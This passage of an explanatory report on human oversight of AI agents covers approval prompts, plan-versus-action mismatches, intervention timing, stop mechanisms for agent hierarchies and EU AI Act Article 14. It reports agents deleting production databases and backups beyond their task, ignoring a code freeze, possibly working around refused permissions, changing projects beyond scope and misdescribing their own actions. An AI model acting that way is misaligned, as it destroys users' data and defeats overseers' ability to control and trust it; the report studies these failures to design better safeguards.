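Participants could have blocked much more overreach with a "never" rule for actions involving private information. Both such actions were overreach, so the rule wouldn't have stopped anything necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about the same as with automated review. But participants didn't know which actions were coming, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

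Some approvals probably reflected what people wanted. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might have been useful. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about examples of what an agent might do. During the simulation, those who wrote rules had to decide on 56 cases of overreach that matched something they had said an agent should never do, and they approved 24.

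Yan added some participants late and assigned them all to the rules group, but the result was similar without them. Only the gap between written rules and individual approval remained reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The participants had no real money or messages at stake. The experiment is reasonable evidence that letting people decide in advance does not by itself make them decide firmly.

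### Where developers put their effort

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put a lot of effort into plans, revising them with the agent and sometimes writing the most important piece of code themselves. Several then took the plan as an accurate account of what the agent went on to do. One looked at the plan and the result but did not care what happened in between.

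These developers rarely watched agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this may be because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Not watching is riskier in a hierarchy, where the migration's plan leads to 1,200 actions an hour. Anthropic also notes that when work is divided among subagents, the user no longer sees it as a single thread of actions.

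*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a more cautious version of the same strategy, in which developers concentrated their supervision on the plan to save effort later, but also kept the plan visible while the agent worked. One developer called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Many developers also want some contact with the agent after planning. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

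A larger survey suggests that developers care most about whether the agent is doing the right job. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The developers were least likely to give agents a lot of autonomy in planning, where 34% did so, compared with 53% for testing. Their most common reason for stepping in, mentioned by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

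The survey also found no clear link between reviewing code carefully and reviewing actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. However, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

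Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked how people handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). People may overstate how carefully they read, so the 48% figure is probably too high.

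People pay attention to unexpected requests, which suggests that reviewing a plan can also help them judge actions. An engineer who knows that billing records come first would notice a request to move support records, but someone who joined the migration halfway through might approve it.

### How a plan and its execution come apart

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the assistant chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. It chose the wrong type of action in only 2.6% of the failures, so a reviewer who checked only the type would have missed most of them.

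*PACT* (2026), a paper on agents that operate apps on a screen, separates three questions: whether the plan is correct, whether the action is correct, and whether the two match. In one example, an agent planned to use an on-screen search box but launched an app instead. Comparing the action with the plan would reveal this mistake.

Comparing the plan with the action would not help in another of the paper's examples. A user asked an agent to turn on location access, which was already on. The agent misread the switch as off, planned to turn it on, and pressed it, which would turn location access off. The action matched the plan, but the result was the opposite of what the user wanted.

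The agent's account of its work can also be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues watched people supervise agents, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it took. In a travel task, the list of actions recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

Agents can also do more than the job requires without breaking any rule. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well.

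The migration could fail in all of these ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The action departs from the plan | A worker moves support records during the billing stage | Comparing the command with the plan |
| The action has a wrong detail | A worker copies postcodes into the phone number column | Reading the exact command |
| The plan rests on a false belief | The plan deletes old records because the orchestrator thinks there is a backup | Looking for the backup |
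| The report is wrong | A worker reports copying 500 rows but copied 50 | Counting the rows |
| The action goes beyond the task | A worker fixing French addresses also changes German ones | Comparing the changes with the brief |

Someone reviewing only the plan could catch the false belief about the backup, but not the other four mistakes, because the plan would be correct in those four cases. Someone reviewing only the deletion command might not know that it depended on a backup.

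### What a prompt has to show

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 24.2% as the prompts improved. Adding only the exact arguments to the short description lowered the rate to 43.3%, and adding the user's original limits and a history of the work lowered it by a similar amount again. Most of the benefit therefore came from the added information rather than from arranging it around the action's overall effect.

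People also refused more safe requests when they had more information, approving 91.7% with the short description and 85.8% with the arranged facts. Suppose these rates held for 1,000 requests, of which 10 were unsafe. Showing people the arranged facts would stop about three more unsafe actions, but also about 58 more safe ones. That could be worthwhile for deletions but not for routine copies.

Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original instructions word for word. The approval prompt should show the exact action from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and the system should check again if the action changes after approval. Reviewers should also be able to open the evidence behind any summary and see where it is missing, because a confident but wrong summary could mislead them.

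Software that writes such summaries also needs the user's instructions. The researchers' monitor, which tracks where data came from, detected 107 of 120 violations. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on several steps, but only 38% without the comparison with the user's limits. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for checking the action against what the user asked for.

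Salerno and colleagues would add whether the action can be reversed, and how. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had obeyed the refusals or found a way around them.

For a deletion in the migration, the engineer's prompt could show:

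- the head of data's request to merge duplicates and fix formatting
- the exact command and the number of customers it would delete
- how many of those customers are already in the new database
- the date of the last backup that someone successfully restored
- one button to refuse this command, and another to forbid removing customers by any method

Without the second button, a worker that could not delete the customers might overwrite their details with blanks.

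## Whether a supervisor can step in before harm is done

An approval prompt gives the engineer time to think, but a supervisor on the loop has to notice a mistake and stop it before it does permanent harm.

### The time a supervisor has

On-the-loop supervision can prevent permanent harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

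Both sides start counting when the action begins. Suppose a worker in the migration starts copying postcodes into the phone number column of the new database, 500 rows every two minutes. The engineer checks a sample of the new data every 20 minutes, needs five minutes to work out what is wrong, and waits up to two minutes for the current command to finish. The old database still has the correct phone numbers, and staff won't use the new one for six hours:

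20 + 5 + 2 = 27 minutes < 360 minutes

The worker spoils nearly 7,000 rows before it stops, but the engineer can erase them and copy them again. If the sales team started using the new database early, though, erasing the bad rows might also erase phone numbers that salespeople had just entered, so 27 minutes could be too long.

Now suppose a worker deletes the inactive customers from the old database, which takes three seconds, and the backups are bad. Even if an alert appears after one second and the stop takes one second to work, the engineer still has to decide. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with only a short description:

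1 + 16.3 + 1 = 18.3 seconds > 3 seconds

A faster alert wouldn't help, because the decision alone takes more than five times as long as the deletion. The company has to require approval before the deletion, remove the permission to delete, or keep deleted records recoverable for a while. If they stayed recoverable for 48 hours, even a check every 20 minutes would be frequent enough.

The average time a supervisor takes to notice a problem is a poor guide to whether they can step in before harm is done. An engineer who usually notices problems within five minutes may take 14 hours to notice one that begins just after they finish work.

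### Patriot missiles in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system shows how on-the-loop supervision of a fast system can fail. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* says the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars. The battery had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

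Sixty seconds is enough time to press a button, but the operators also had to discover that the system was wrong. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had poor links to other air defenses and that operators had learned to trust the software. The operators could see the supposed missile at once but had little outside information to show that it was an aircraft.

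Commanders then put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready, but kept the batteries in automatic mode. On April 2, a battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile. A second battery did the same seconds later, and the matching reports made operators more confident, according to a military summary in the AI Incident Database. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order launched a missile that destroyed the aircraft.

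An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had followed their training. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

After the second incident, the Air Force required Patriot units to get permission before firing, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. The board still recommended more operator control, because friendly flights had outnumbered those missiles by about 4,000 to one. In the migration, waiting for approval usually only delays the work, so the company has an easier choice than an air defense crew.

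### Databases lost in seconds

AI agents can leave people even less time to step in. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single API call to its cloud host, Railway. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

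Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of everything in the account. A person deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the data immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway gave a similar explanation to another customer, who had lost data on April 13.

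The user had no chance to intervene during those nine seconds, and PocketOS had to manage without its data until Railway recovered it. A company can't count on a recovery that depends on backups it doesn't control.

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had put a "code and action freeze" in place. When he questioned the agent afterwards, it produced a message saying it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the deletion shows that the freeze did not block the agent's commands and so worked only if the agent obeyed it.

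These two cases show that a person can be following an agent's work and still have no time to prevent the damage, but they are too few to show how often agents destroy data.

### Stopping a whole hierarchy

Each of those incidents involved one agent. In a hierarchy, a supervisor has to stop every agent that can still act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents' interactions can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene.

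Suppose the engineer's stop button stops the orchestrator and the four lead agents, but the 40 workers continue until they finish their current briefs. If each worker is halfway through a brief of 50 actions, together they will take another 1,000 actions. If 0.5% of actions are irreversible, five of those would be.

Sending the stop signal directly to the workers is much better, but each may still finish the action it has started. If each of 40 workers has an independent 1% chance of missing the signal, there is a 33% chance that at least one carries on. The orchestrator also needs to receive the signal, because otherwise it might treat the stopped workers as failures and start replacements.

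Blocking the agents' access at the database avoids many of these problems, since the database can reject commands from all 40 workers at once. However, an abrupt halt can leave the data worse than either the original or the finished version. If the workers stop halfway through converting country names to codes, some French customers will be under "France" and others under "FR", so a search for either will miss some of them. If a worker closes a customer's account in the old billing system and stops before opening one in the new system, nobody will bill that customer.

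Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which applies either all of them or none. This would solve the country-code problem if the whole conversion were one transaction. The billing move is harder because an ordinary transaction covers only one database. The company could instead let each worker finish moving its current customer before stopping. That takes longer, so the engineer might need both a normal pause that leaves the records consistent and an emergency stop for when another second of work could do more damage than a half-finished move.

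Someone also has to work out what each worker had completed. At three minutes per unfinished brief, checking 40 would take two hours. An engineer who expects that much work may take longer to decide how to respond to an ambiguous alert. Pausing only the affected branch, as OrchVis does, makes a false alarm less disruptive.

### Stopping sooner or making the harm reversible

A company can stop the agents faster by pausing them or revoking their permissions. The other tools in the table extend the time before the agents' mistakes become permanent.

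| Tool | Use in the migration | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Workers stop at the next safe point | A three-second deletion finishes first |
| Revoked permissions | The database refuses further commands from the agents | Commands already running may finish, and others may stop halfway |
| Staged changes | Changes wait in a list until the engineer applies them | The engineer may approve a long list without reading it |
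| Rollback | The company restores an earlier version of the data | It may lose good work done since then |
| Delayed commitment | Deleted customers stay recoverable for 48 hours | Nobody may notice within 48 hours |

Revoking the PocketOS agent's token would have taken longer than the deletion. A token limited to one project and a test environment would have been more useful, because it doesn't depend on a person reacting. Railway now lets agents connect with short-lived tokens, and users choose which projects an agent can reach.

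Railway also extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and now delays the deletion of backups. Users could already review a set of staged changes and discard any of them before the set took effect. Abdelwahab summarizes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

A 48-hour delay would still fail if an agent deleted records at six on a Friday evening and nobody looked until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The company would need to alert someone on call or count the 48 hours in working time. The delay must also cover deletions made by commands inside the database. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run such a command asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different" because PocketOS had lost the storage itself. A worker deleting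 inactive customers would also run a command inside the database, so Railway's delay wouldn't protect those records. The company could instead have the database hide the records and delete them two days later.

A more basic limit is that rollback can't always undo an action's effects on the outside world. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a company can restore its code while a message the agent sent remains public. They found a clear description of recovery in only two of the 63 documents they examined. Zhu and Cai's review of research on agents similarly found better evidence that agents can act than that anyone can recover from agents' mistakes. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. A company could test its button by starting a harmless practice deletion and timing how long it takes to stop all 40 workers.

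### What interruption rates can't show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in around 9% of turns and new users in 5%.

On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

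A question from an agent can protect better than an interruption, because the agent can ask before it acts. But the agent asked for approval or confirmation of an action in only 11% of its stops, while in 35% it offered the user a choice of approaches. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. The PocketOS agent deleted the data without asking first, although it could have asked.

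None of these figures shows whether people interrupted in time. Stopping an agent one second before a deletion counts the same as stopping it one minute after. The rate also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Many interruptions have nothing to do with harm. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step themselves.

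Turn length gives some idea of how quickly users would have to react. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in half of all turns a user had less than that to read what the agent was doing and stop it. The longest turns give people more time but are harder to follow. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

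A fall in human interventions can be a good sign. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct, or they may have supervised less closely.

To find out whether people step in soon enough, a company would need to record four times for each harmful action: when it began, when someone noticed it, when the stop took effect and when the harm became irreversible. It could then calculate:

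share stopped in time = harmful actions stopped before the deadline ÷ all harmful actions that began

If agents began 20 harmful actions and people stopped six in time, the share of harmful actions stopped in time would be 30%, whether users interrupted 5% of turns or 9%. The company would have to search for harmful actions that nobody interrupted to avoid overstating this share.

### What EU law requires

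The current text of the European Union's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

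That last requirement is especially relevant to hierarchies. If a button stopped all 40 workers but left customers without a billing account, it would be hard to call the result a safe state. The article also requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which could justify stronger controls for fast agents.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but an amendment took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new start dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The delay covers the section containing Article 14, according to *Article 113* of the Act.

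Many agents may never fall under Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. An agent migrating an ordinary customer database would probably fall outside it, even if a mistake could ruin the company. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

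Article 14 sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect. A button that safely halts all 40 workers within two minutes might satisfy its wording, but would not stop a deletion that takes three seconds. The article's broader aim of preventing or minimizing risks could support requiring delayed deletion or narrower permissions, though neither appears in its text.
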